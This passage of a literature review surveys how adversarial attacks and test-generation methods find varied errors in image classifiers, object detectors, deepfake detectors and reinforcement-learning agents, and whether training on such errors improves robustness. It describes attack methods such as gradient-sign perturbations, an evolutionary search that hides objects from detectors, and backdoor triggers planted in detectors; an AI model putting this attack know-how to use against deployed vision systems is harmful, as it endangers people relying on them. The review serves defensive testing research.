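Scionis and colleagues also want to measure the worst case, but not at a single perturbation budget. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defended models moved by at least five places in the ranking. They therefore use attacks that search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, which give robust accuracy at every budget at once.

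No single attack is best on every image. Suppose attack P fools a classifier on two images with changes of 0.3 and 0.9, and attack Q fools it on the same images with changes of 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping the smaller change for each image gives 0.3 and 0.4, which is better than either attack alone. Scionis and colleagues do this with every attack in their pool and call the result the attack frontier. The pool includes restarts from random points and runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

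Running the whole pool would take too long, so they choose a subset of attacks and divide a fixed number of queries among them. A greedy algorithm starts with nothing and repeatedly makes the addition with the largest value of

gain = (increase in optimality) / (extra queries).

Optimality measures how close the subset's robust accuracy curve comes to the frontier, with 1 for a perfect match. The algorithm selected the subset using 17 models, and the researchers tested it on 13 others.

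With 12,000 queries per image, the chosen attacks came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. This test favours the chosen attacks because AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so the researchers had to reconstruct its curve from ten budgets. At the standard L∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average.

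Judging by how the algorithm allocated its queries, trying different wrong classes is a useful extra in some settings for a tester who wants only the worst case, after the options that need fewer queries. With 12,000 queries, the algorithm used 43% of them on runs aimed at particular wrong classes under L0 and 39% under L2, but less than 1% under L∞ and none under L1. With only 4,000 queries, it used none on such runs under any norm.

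This method also discards the labels and keeps only the smallest change. But unlike AutoAttack, it keeps running after the first error, so a tester could save the wrong label and the distance from every run without extra queries.

### Aiming straight at errors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, reject the comparison with ordinary software. Their argument runs as follows:

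1. General-purpose testing tools try to run as many parts of a program as possible, because a bug could be anywhere and of any kind.
2. If a tester is looking for one specific kind of bug, a directed search works better. To find bugs that occur when two parts of a program run at once, for example, the tester should favour inputs that bring the program closer to that situation.
3. A classifier has one job, and failure has an exact definition: some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class.
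4. Testers should therefore favour the inputs that come closest to meeting this definition.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which treats every misclassification as the same kind of bug. Someone who wants varied errors denies this. "The car reads a stop sign as 'priority road'" is also an exact definition of failure, and a directed search for it would favour different inputs from a search for any misclassification.

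Wang and colleagues propose two scores for an altered image x′ with true class y:

margin score = highest logit of any wrong class − logit of y

loss score = −log(probability of y).

Suppose the true class is A, and one altered version of the four-pixel image has logits of 2.6 for A, 2.4 for B and 1.0 for C, while another has 2.6, 2.2 and 2.2. The margin scores are −0.2 and −0.4, so the first version looks more promising. By loss, the second looks more promising, with a score of 0.85 against 0.70, because its two wrong classes have more probability in total. In the experiments, the two scores usually ranked images in nearly the same order.

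There are three ways to compute each score, which makes six metrics. The forward version runs the classifier on the altered image. The backward version estimates the result from the gradient at the original image:

estimated score at x + δ = score at x + δ · (gradient of the score at x).

One gradient can estimate the score for any number of small changes, but the estimate is unreliable for large ones. The mixed version uses the gradient for small changes and runs the classifier for large ones. If the tester allows every change within an L∞ budget of ε, the change with the highest estimated loss is ε × sign(gradient). This is the fast gradient sign method, so adversarial attacks are a special case of directed testing.

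### The comparison on four datasets

Wang and colleagues compared their metrics with three measures of diversity on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In each of five rounds, they altered every test image in many ways and kept the version that a metric ranked highest for the next round. Some tests used small distortions, and others used natural changes such as rotation, blur and zoom.

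The closest competing method ranked each altered image by how far the network's internal activations had moved from those for the original. The table shows a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on the selected images after natural changes. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 67.73%.

| Metric | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward margin | 3.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Forward loss | 3.18% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
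| Difference in final-layer activations | 4.77% | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Difference in middle-layer activations | 7.33% | 0.92% | 0.77% |

The directed metrics did better in every round, though all four metrics found errors on nearly every image. The gap was much wider with small distortions. After three rounds, the backward metrics were close to ten times as effective as the diversity measures, which rarely found an error. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the diversity measures' rankings of small distortions agreed with the loss score's ranking little better than random rankings would. They scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones about 0.52.

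Part of this result follows from the definitions. An image's margin score is positive exactly when the classifier gets it wrong. If any first-round candidate causes an error, the forward margin must rank an error first, and no other metric can do better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with unlimited computing power could run the classifier on every altered image and pick out the errors, which is in effect what the forward margin does.

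The small-distortion test also favored the backward metrics, which used the gradient to construct the most promising change, while the other metrics selected from 140 random changes. But the forward metrics were among those limited to random changes, and they still beat the diversity measures, so the advantage does not come only from the gradient.

More importantly, the experiment counted misclassified images, not kinds of error. The competing measure in the table is the distance between one altered image and its original, not the variety within a set of errors. The results are good evidence that such distance measures are a poor way to find errors, but they do not show whether a directed search finds fewer kinds of error.

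Wang and colleagues accept that diversity matters when testing for fairness, because a tester who used images from only one group of people would miss a classifier's errors on another group. It is hard to limit this concession to fairness, because the kind of error also matters elsewhere, such as when a mistake could make a car either stop for no reason or drive across a junction.

One compromise is to keep the margin for each wrong class, not just for the one with the highest logit. This would rank the altered images separately for each wrong label. It would require no extra runs of the classifier, because the tester already has to compare the logits of all the wrong classes to find the highest.

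### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage was one of the first proxies for variety. It is modeled on code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code a test suite runs. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If the tests push 230 of a network's 1,000 neurons over the threshold, coverage is 23%.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test suite. They added a term rewarding evenly spread activations to two standard attacks, so that the attacks would raise coverage while trying to cause errors. They used these attacks to build 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. The eight networks, two attacks and four coverage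 thresholds gave 64 results for each property they examined.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first column counts only correlations of at least 0.7, while the second counts every negative correlation, however weak. Counting weak correlations too, 23 were positive and 33 were negative for attack success, and only one of the negative ones was strong (−0.83). These figures suggest that coverage has no consistent link with finding errors, but they don't show that raising coverage does harm.

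The design may also have produced some of the negative correlations. As the researchers increased the weight on even activations from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Optimizing an attack for two goals leaves less room to optimize for either. Still, a tester who made coverage a goal would face the same trade-off.

The results on predicted labels matter most for variety of errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured evenness as the entropy of the labels divided by its highest possible value, so 1 means that every label is equally common. Evenness rarely rose with coverage, which suggests that coverage is a poor stand-in for varied behaviour. Some labels activate more neurons than others, and raising coverage pushed the images towards those labels. Harel-Canada and colleagues still think that a test suite should produce varied outputs, and reject only the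 use of coverage to achieve this.

### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a measure that depends only on the images, so that a tester could apply it before running the classifier or labelling anything. They describe each image with the features that VGG-16 extracts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and put the features of a whole test set in a matrix V with one row per image. The geometric diversity of the set is

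G = det(V × Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and det is the determinant. This number is the square of the volume that the rows span.

With two images and two features, the rows span a parallelogram. If the images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the area is 1 and G is 1. If they have features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the parallelogram is thin, with an area of 0.1, and G is 0.01. G is 0 if two images are identical, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The set also can't contain more images than there are features, because G would always be 0.

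The researchers checked geometric diversity on sets of 100 images from a single class, gradually replacing some with images from other classes. The measure rose with each class they added. Another measure, based on how well the images compress together, did not rise consistently and took about an hour to compute for each set.

They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted how many of their fault clusters each set revealed. On two MNIST networks, a Fashion-MNIST network and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between a set's geometric diversity and the number of clusters it revealed was between 0.25 and 0.39. On the same networks, the correlation for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only 2 of the 20 results were statistically significant.

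Geometric diversity is the better guide, but a weak one. The squared correlations are 0.06 to 0.15, so differences in diversity account for at most about 15% of the variation in how the sets rank. A tester who picks the more diverse of two sets will often pick the one that reveals fewer faults.

The evidence could also be circular, because VGG-16 supplies both the diversity scores and the features that define the clusters. A more varied set might cover more clusters of any kind, whether or not they relate to errors. The researchers therefore clustered all the test images, including those the classifier got right, and checked whether sets that covered more of these clusters also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation. This makes the simplest form of circularity unlikely, although a different network might still group the errors differently.

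These tests used natural images. Two adversarial versions of the same photograph may have almost the same VGG-16 features but very different effects on the classifier. Geometric diversity would then count them as near duplicates.

### How quickly each method collects fault types

Rahman and Eisty measured both the number and variety of errors in the same experiment. Their learning-based testing method trains a small network to imitate the classifier under test. It then makes many slightly damaged copies of this network and selects the adversarial examples on which the copies' outputs most often differ from the original network's. These inputs probably lie near a decision boundary, so the real classifier is more likely to misclassify them.

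They compared the method with several others, including three that take different approaches:

- DeepGini selects inputs on which the classifier's probabilities are spread over several classes.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) looks for inputs in regions where there is little training data.
- Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) looks for inputs whose activations are unusual compared with those for the training data.

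The table averages the scores over the twelve comparisons on MNIST. The error score is the number of errors a method selected divided by the most it could have selected. The fault type score measures how quickly a method finds different fault types, compared with an ideal order.

| Method | Error score | Fault type score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Learning-based testing | 0.92 | 0.53 |
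| Random choice | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| DSA | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| KDE | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The two methods that favour unusual inputs found the fewest errors but found different fault types fastest. Rahman and Eisty say their own method comes third for fault types, after these two, but on MNIST DeepGini beat their method in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

The reported scores are inconsistent, though the pattern they show is plausible. In the first comparison, the classifier got about 42% of the altered images wrong, and random choice had an error score of 0.87. By the definition of the score, random choice must have selected about 87% of all the images to get that result. KDE selected the same number, so it left out only about 13%. Even if the classifier got all of those wrong, KDE should have scored at least 0.69, but its reported score is 0.18. Because of this inconsistency and the fault type scores above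 1 mentioned earlier, the experiment is weak evidence for any particular ranking of the methods.

### What a repeated error is worth

The disagreement is partly about whether a tester learns anything from a second error of the same type. A second 7 → 1 adds nothing to a list of what a classifier can be made to do, but it does help in estimating how often each error occurs. In the example with ten faults, a tester who kept one error per fault would not know that one fault caused 91% of the failures and probably deserved attention first.

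For repairing a classifier, both the variety and the number of errors matter. In the retraining experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, training on some of the errors in a fault cluster corrected most of the others but not all, so errors in the same cluster are only partly redundant.

The other difference is that each extra test takes only computing time, because Wang and colleagues make small or familiar changes to images that already have labels and assume that the labels still apply. The tester has little reason to avoid repeats, since they can collect every error and sort the errors by wrong label afterwards.

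Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider a tester who has a large collection of unlabelled images, such as photographs from a car's camera. A person has to label each image before anyone knows whether the classifier was right. If checking an error takes a minute, the 283 errors needed to find all ten faults would take almost five hours, while ten well-chosen errors would take ten minutes. No existing measure lets a tester choose that well, and one with a correlation of about 0.3 would save much less time. But even a modest saving matters when testing is limited mainly by people's time.

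Labelling again takes a lot of work when a search can make large changes to labelled images, as BayesWarp can, because a person then has to check the new labels. If 3,000 apparent errors fall under eight wrong labels, the tester could check ten images for each label, 80 in total, before deciding which labels to examine more closely.

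## Does training on varied errors make a classifier more robust?

A developer who has found many errors can use the altered images as training data. The usual method is adversarial training, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write as one problem inside another:

choose the network's weights to minimise: the average over the training images of (the maximum loss at x + δ, subject to ||δ|| ≤ ε).

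The inner problem is the search for the worst error within a perturbation budget. In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack the current network on each image, within the budget ε.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the altered images their true labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

A version that takes less computation is to attack a trained network once, store the altered images, and train the network further on them (fine-tuning).

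### Why varied errors might help

In the earlier example of classifier B, moving only the nearest boundary from 1 to 2 raised the minimal perturbation only to 1.1. If training on errors in all three wrong classes moved each boundary out by 1, the minimal perturbation would grow to 2. Training on examples aimed at many classes might therefore correct more of the boundary than training on the nearest errors.

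This argument is weaker when the developer attacks the network again after each update. Once the boundary with class 1 has moved, the next untargeted attack pushes images into class 2, and a later one into class 3, so the network eventually trains on errors into all three. Variety should matter more when the developer makes the altered images only once.

Even repeated attacks may favour some labels. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with untargeted projected gradient descent and found that it mistook the altered images for some classes more often than others. The classes it wrongly chose more often tended to have lower robust accuracy themselves. Sun and colleagues suspect that the imbalance contributes to the low accuracy, but the correlation does not establish this.

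### The LeNet experiment

Rozsa and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with LeNet, a small network. They trained three copies from different random starting points and made altered images against each one. For each kind of altered image, they fine-tuned every copy three times, with the images in a different order each time, which gave nine networks to test.

The test used the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits and 70,000 altered digits that the networks had not seen in training. The altered digits came in 14 types, with 5,000 of each:

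- one type from the fast gradient sign method
- one from the fast gradient value method
- nine from the hot/cold method, which pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class, with one type for each class from the most to the least similar
- two from the hot/cold method aimed at the most similar class, with the change enlarged by 5% or 10%
- one from a hot/cold variant that uses only the signs of the gradients

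The table shows the average error rates.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Error on ordinary digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| A million randomly distorted digits | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| Fast gradient value | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold with signs, 5 target classes | 0.733% | 29.29% |
| Hot/cold, 5 target classes | 0.723% | 21.52% |
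| Hot/cold, 9 target classes | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, 9 target classes, changes enlarged by 5% | 0.673% | 14.85% |

Fine-tuning on altered images reduced error on both ordinary and altered digits. The best set of images cut the error on ordinary digits by 28%, or about 26 fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits. It cut the error on altered digits by 49 percentage points, but fine-tuning on images from the fast gradient sign method, which makes only one altered image per digit, cut it by 33 points.

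### More target classes or more images?

Going from five target classes to nine reduced the error on altered digits by only 0.42 points, although the test favoured the nine-class networks. Four of the 14 types aimed at classes that the five-class networks had not trained against. Training against the five most similar classes apparently gave nearly as much protection against images aimed at the other four as training against all nine.

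The gap between the untargeted methods and the hot/cold method is larger but harder to interpret, because the nine-class set was about nine times as large as the fast gradient value set. The difference in size may account for some of the improvement. The results with a million randomly distorted digits show that ordinary images are a poor substitute for adversarial ones, but they don't measure how much extra adversarial images would help without extra target classes.

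The number of adversarial examples can matter by itself. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) varied how many generated adversarial examples were used to fine-tune a text classifier. Robustness rose up to 50 generated examples per real one, then fell.

The LeNet results also depend on how closely the training images resembled the test images. Adding five target classes reduced the error from 31.06% to 29.29% for a method based on gradient signs, and from 29.61% to 21.52% for one based on raw gradients. Of the 14 test types, 12 used raw gradients and two used signs, which may explain much of the difference. Also, 12 of the 14 types came from the hot/cold method or its variants, so the test favoured networks trained on hot/cold images.

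### Pushing past the boundary

The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison, since both training sets had about 340,000 images and the same nine target classes, and differed only in that the second contained hard positives. A hard positive is a training image that has been altered more than enough to be misclassified but keeps its true label. If a change of length 2 was just enough to cause an error, Rozsa and colleagues used a change of length 2.1.

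This small extension reduced the error from 21.10% to 14.85%, a much larger effect than adding four target classes. This may be because a network trained on an image right at the boundary learns very little about what lies beyond it. If the boundary is at distance 1 in some direction, a network that learns to label the image at 1 correctly may still get an image at 1.03 wrong, whereas one that learns from an image at 1.05 probably gets both right.

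The test may exaggerate the benefit, because two of its 14 types were also enlarged. A 44-point drop in error on those two types would account for the whole improvement, and Rozsa and colleagues report only the overall error rates.

They also grouped training images by PASS, their score for how similar an altered image looks to the original. Networks trained only on the most similar images made more errors on both ordinary and altered digits than networks trained on images with intermediate scores. Networks trained only on the least similar images also did worse than the intermediate group. Altering training images enough to cross the classifier's decision boundary therefore helps, but altering them too much reduces the benefit.

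Sun and colleagues recommend training on examples close to the decision boundary, because large changes are hard for a network to learn from. Their method stops each attack as soon as the predicted label changes, then trains on the last correctly classified version and the first misclassified one. It also pushes the network's probabilities for these images toward an even spread across the classes.

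*FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) studies the same unevenness between classes. In its supplement, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) compared Sun and colleagues' method with TRADES, the form of adversarial training on which that method builds. On CIFAR-10, the method had higher accuracy than TRADES on ordinary images (86.5% versus 82.0%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (45.9% versus 49.8%). The lower accuracy under attack is consistent with the view that examples near the boundary give less protection, although the method also changes things other than the examples' distance from the boundary.

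Zhang and colleagues also reduce the influence of the most extreme examples. They make several altered versions of each image and weight each version in proportion to exp(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, versions with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3 get weights of 59%, 36% and 5%, instead of a third each.

Their goal, however, is to lower the probability that a random change near the image causes an error, and their method improves on that measure. A developer who expects an attacker to search for the worst case has more reason to keep the difficult examples.

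### Attacking the retrained network

Rozsa and colleagues made their test images by attacking the three original networks. They report no new attack on the fine-tuned networks, so the 14.85% error rate does not show how easily an attacker could fool them.

A test with stored adversarial images cannot distinguish a small gain in robustness from a large one. Suppose fine-tuning moves a boundary from distance 1 to 1.05. The network now correctly labels the old adversarial example just beyond 1, but a new attack succeeds at 1.06. The network would also label the old example correctly if fine-tuning had moved the boundary to 3.

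Even the base networks correctly labelled about 36% of the altered digits, because many came from attacks on the other two copies. If each copy supplied a third of the test images and failed on all of its own, it failed on only about 46% of the images from the other two. Accuracy on the stored images therefore partly measures how well attacks transfer between networks.

A better test would be to attack each fine-tuned network again, targeting every wrong class in turn, and record the distance to each class. This would show whether training had moved all the boundaries or only those the stored images crossed.

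### Varying the targets with the same amount of training

Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of target classes. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on images from one, five or ten generators, each aimed at a different class. They trained every version for 40,000 steps, with 64 ordinary and 64 altered images per step.

They tested the networks with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method that targeted random classes. The table shows accuracy on the altered images for three sizes of change, measured in L2 norm. All three sizes are far above the usual limit of 0.5.

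| Target classes in training | Size 1.7 | Size 2.6 | Size 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 73.7% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 86.6% | 81.4% | 73.9% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 84.8% | 79.1% |

Training with more target classes made the classifier more robust, especially against large changes. But most of the protection came from the first class, even though the test attack usually aimed at other classes. Against a second attack, which used a trained generator, training with five classes and with ten gave almost the same accuracy (78.9% and 78.6% for the largest changes).

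Han and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, but not the number of distinct images. With one generator, the network would have trained on the same altered version of each image about 50 times, while with ten it could train on ten versions about five times each. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less repetition. They also made all the test images using the original network, so their results have the same weakness as those of Rozsa and colleagues.

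Medi and colleagues attacked the retrained networks. They compared ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a version that draws each image's target class evenly from the wrong classes. Both used the same budget and made new altered images throughout training.

With evenly drawn targets, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 84.0% to 87.3%, but accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks fell from 45.6% to 43.6%. Robust accuracy for the weakest class rose from 16.9% to 19.0%, though results varied by one to two points between runs. Drawing targets evenly thus made the network slightly less robust overall, but perhaps made its robustness a little more even across classes.

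The drop in overall robustness may come from weaker attacks during training. An attack that must produce a particular wrong class usually raises the loss less than one that can produce any wrong class. Medi and colleagues' full method compensates by adjusting the budget for each class, and it chooses targets by how often the network wrongly predicts them. Under AutoAttack, it scored 45.0% overall and 18.7% on the worst class, compared with 45.7% and 15.4% for ordinary adversarial training.

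No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of target classes while holding the amount of training data fixed. Medi and colleagues varied how evenly the targets were spread across classes, but their untargeted attack could also cause misclassification into several classes.

A direct test could build two training sets from the same 54,000 MNIST digits, each containing one altered version of every digit. In the first set, every digit would be altered to make the classifier mistake it for the most similar wrong class. In the second, 6,000 digits would be altered toward the most similar wrong class, 6,000 toward the second most similar, and so on through all nine. Because the sets would share the same digits and size, a new attack on the retrained networks could show more clearly how the choice of target classes affects robustness. The developer would also need to match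 the sizes of the alterations, since reaching a less similar class usually takes a larger one.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* also uses errors for training. For each testing tool, the researchers selected 1,000 altered images, spread as evenly as possible over the seed inputs and target classes, and fine-tuned the network for ten passes through the data. The table shows how accuracy on ordinary test images changed for BayesWarp, which searches for smooth changes to important parts of an image, and for AutoAttack.

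| Network | Dataset | BayesWarp | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | +0.44 points | −2.03 points |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | +0.41 points | −2.27 points |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | +0.74 points | −1.64 points |

BayesWarp's images also improved accuracy more than those from the three other testing tools. The paper attributes this partly to the greater variety of errors that BayesWarp finds. Each tool supplied 1,000 images, so quantity doesn't explain the result, but the tools differ in other ways. For example, BayesWarp's images were much closer to ordinary ones than AutoAttack's, which could explain why they did less harm to accuracy on ordinary images. Comparing varied and repetitive sets of BayesWarp images would separate the effect of variety from these other differences.

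The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a network fine-tuned for the same time on ordinary images, so some of the gain could come from training longer.

More importantly, the paper does not measure whether fine-tuning made the networks harder to attack. Training on AutoAttack's images lowered ordinary accuracy, but it may also have made the networks more robust, as adversarial training did in Medi and colleagues' experiments. There, ordinary training gave 94.0% accuracy on unaltered images but only 2.7% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 48.2%.

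Rozsa and colleagues also measured only ordinary accuracy in their preliminary ImageNet experiment. They fine-tuned GoogLeNet on the ordinary training images plus about 250,000 hot/cold images aimed at up to 20 classes per photograph. They report that the error rate fell by 0.000207 percentage points per added image, to 30.6%. Over 250,000 images, that would be a fall of 52 points from a starting error of more than 80%. Such a high starting error is implausible, so the reported gain is probably far too large.

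### Varied attacks on deepfake detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tests whether training on altered images from a variety of attacks helps. It can't test whether a variety of target classes helps, because a deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as real or fake, so each picture has only one possible wrong label.

One study trained five detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset, using 80% ordinary and 20% altered images. The altered images came from projected gradient descent (PGD), the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), FPBA, which also changes an image's frequency patterns, or a mixture of these. In a mixture, each source supplied an equal part of the 20%, so adding variety did not add altered images.

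The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks. "Same design" means the test images came from an attack on a detector with the same architecture. Celeb-DF is a second dataset, which the detectors were not trained on.

| Altered images in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other design |
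|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, training on more varied attacks protected the detectors much better. Adding attacks on other detectors helped especially against images made to fool a detector of a different design. On Celeb-DF, however, all three kinds of adversarial training in the table made the detectors easier to fool than no adversarial training. On unaltered Celeb-DF images, every strategy for which Serrano and colleagues give results still did slightly better than ordinary training.

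The 1.1% success rate also depends on familiar attacks. The detectors had trained on all three kinds of attack used in the test, and the test images came from attacks on the original detectors, not the retrained ones. Serrano and colleagues therefore also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. Their detailed results allow a comparison with training on just one attack, here for detectors of the same design on FaceForensics++:

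| Unfamiliar attack | Success after training on one other attack | Success after training on both others |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% (FGSM) or 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FGSM | 31.1% (PGD) or 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FPBA | 29.5% (PGD) or 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% |

Training on both PGD and FGSM images helped greatly against PGD and slightly against FGSM, but it protected less against FPBA than training on PGD images alone did. The total number of altered images was fixed, so adding FGSM images halved the number of PGD images, which had protected the detectors better than FGSM images had.

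## Detectors, agents and language models

Counting wrong labels works for a classifier, but an object detector, a walking robot or a chatbot can fail in ways that nobody has listed in advance. To count these failures, the tester first has to decide which wrong outputs to treat as the same failure.

### Missed objects, invented objects and wrong names

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives the box a label and a confidence score. It discards boxes whose score falls below a chosen threshold. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes attacks that cause three kinds of error:

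- The detector misses a real object.
- It invents an object where there is none.
- It draws the right box but gives it the wrong name.

*ODPure* (2026) distinguishes the same three kinds in detectors with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training.

Each kind of error affects the standard scores differently. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds and names correctly. Suppose a street scene contains four objects:

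| Error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Misses two objects | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Invents four objects | 4/8 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Misnames two objects | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |

Attacks on real detectors fit this pattern. In *TOG* (2020), attacks that made objects vanish greatly reduced recall, while attacks that changed objects' class labels kept the same bounding boxes but reduced precision.

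Many tests score detectors by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall and can fall because of any of these errors or a misplaced box. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which tests attacks on detectors for radar images, therefore reports misses and false alarms separately. Its attack made one detector miss 41% of the objects and raise about one false alarm per image.

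A tester can divide the errors further by the class of object. If a car's detector recognises vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, it can miss three kinds of object, report three kinds that are not there, and mistake one kind for another in six ways. That makes 12 failure categories, or C × (C + 1) for C classes.

Wrong labels are harder to count in an object detector than in a classifier. *BadDet+* (2026) points out that a detector can make several predictions for one object, so it may label a person both "pedestrian" and "vehicle". Many tests count this as a successful attack because the wrong label appears. But a car that brakes for anything labelled "pedestrian" would still brake, so the tester should also record whether the correct label remains.

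### A search for one kind of detector error

*Evoattack* (Chan and Cheng, 2025) describes a black-box evolutionary search that makes detectors miss objects. In each round, the search adds small changes to copies of a picture, inside the boxes the detector drew in the previous round. A copy's fitness is the sum of the confidence scores for the objects still detected, and lower is better. The search stops when the detector finds no objects.

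This fitness steers the search towards only one kind of error, missed objects. Detecting an object that isn't there would raise the sum, and mislabelling an object with the same confidence would leave it unchanged. The sum also does not reflect which object is missed. If the detector finds a pedestrian and a parked car, each with a confidence of 0.9, removing either one leaves a sum of 0.9, although missing the pedestrian is far more dangerous.

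In early tests on 30 photographs, EvoAttack had to change almost twice as many pixels to hide the objects from the detector Faster R-CNN as from another detector, RetinaNet. It might still be easier to make Faster R-CNN report objects that aren't there than to make RetinaNet do so.

McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, developed a successor to EvoAttack that fools detectors with less noise. They aimed to make the change smaller, not to find a wider range of errors. To find all 12 categories in the car example, a tester could give each one its own cell in a MAP-Elites grid.

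### Agents that fail over time

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A tester sets up a situation, such as a car park with some spaces taken, and checks whether the agent completes its task. The tester varies the whole situation instead of slightly altering one input, so there is usually no perturbation budget.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the case for varied faults to such agents and looks for these faults with quality-diversity search. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, have the same aim but use a search with two objectives. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, extends INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella designed to find situations where an agent is likely to fail. INDAGO-Nexus works as follows:

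1. Start with situations in which the agent failed during training.
2. Estimate how likely the agent is to fail in each one, using a small neural network trained on the agent's training records. This avoids running the simulator.
3. Measure how far each situation is from those already in an archive.
4. Combine and mutate the situations, favouring those with the best trade-offs between likely failure and distance from the archive.
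5. When progress stalls, add one situation to the archive and start again.
6. Run the agent in every archived situation to see whether it really fails.

Bartlett and colleagues tested three agents. The first parks a car in situations that differ in the target space, the car's starting position and direction, and which spaces are already taken. The second makes a simulated humanoid walk, starting from different joint positions and speeds. The third drives a car along tracks with different bends.

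They counted distinct failures by what the agent did, not by how the situation looked. For the two cars, they recorded the vehicle's path in each failed test, and for the humanoid, its vertical movement. An algorithm then grouped similar recordings, and each group counted as one distinct failure. The table shows medians over 50 runs.

| Agent | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Time to first failure with INDAGO-Nexus |
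|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 | 18% shorter |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 36% shorter |
| Self-driving car | 3 | 5.5 | 67% shorter |

For the parking agent, INDAGO found more failures in total (14.5 against 10), although they were of fewer kinds.

It is less clear that the diversity objective caused the improvement for the self-driving car. INDAGO-Nexus rewards varied situations, but the failing tracks it found were no more varied than INDAGO's (an entropy score of 57 against 62). The car's failures were still spread more evenly over the groups (72 against 34). The number of distinct failures also varied widely, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6.

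How the tool picks a situation for the archive also affected the results, but the better method differed between the two systems. For the parking agent, picking the best compromise between the two objectives found more distinct failures than picking the situation most likely to cause a failure. For the self-driving car, picking the situation most likely to cause a failure gave slightly better results.

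The grouping can miss differences between failures. A humanoid that falls forwards and one that falls backwards may have almost the same vertical movement, which could help explain why both tools found only one kind of fall. The grouping can also exaggerate differences. The researchers padded short recordings with zeros to make them all the same length, so two cars that follow the same path but crash at different times may end up in different groups.

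The comparison also lacks random search, which would have been a useful baseline given how well it did in the experiments by Sorokin and colleagues.

### Rainbow Teaming

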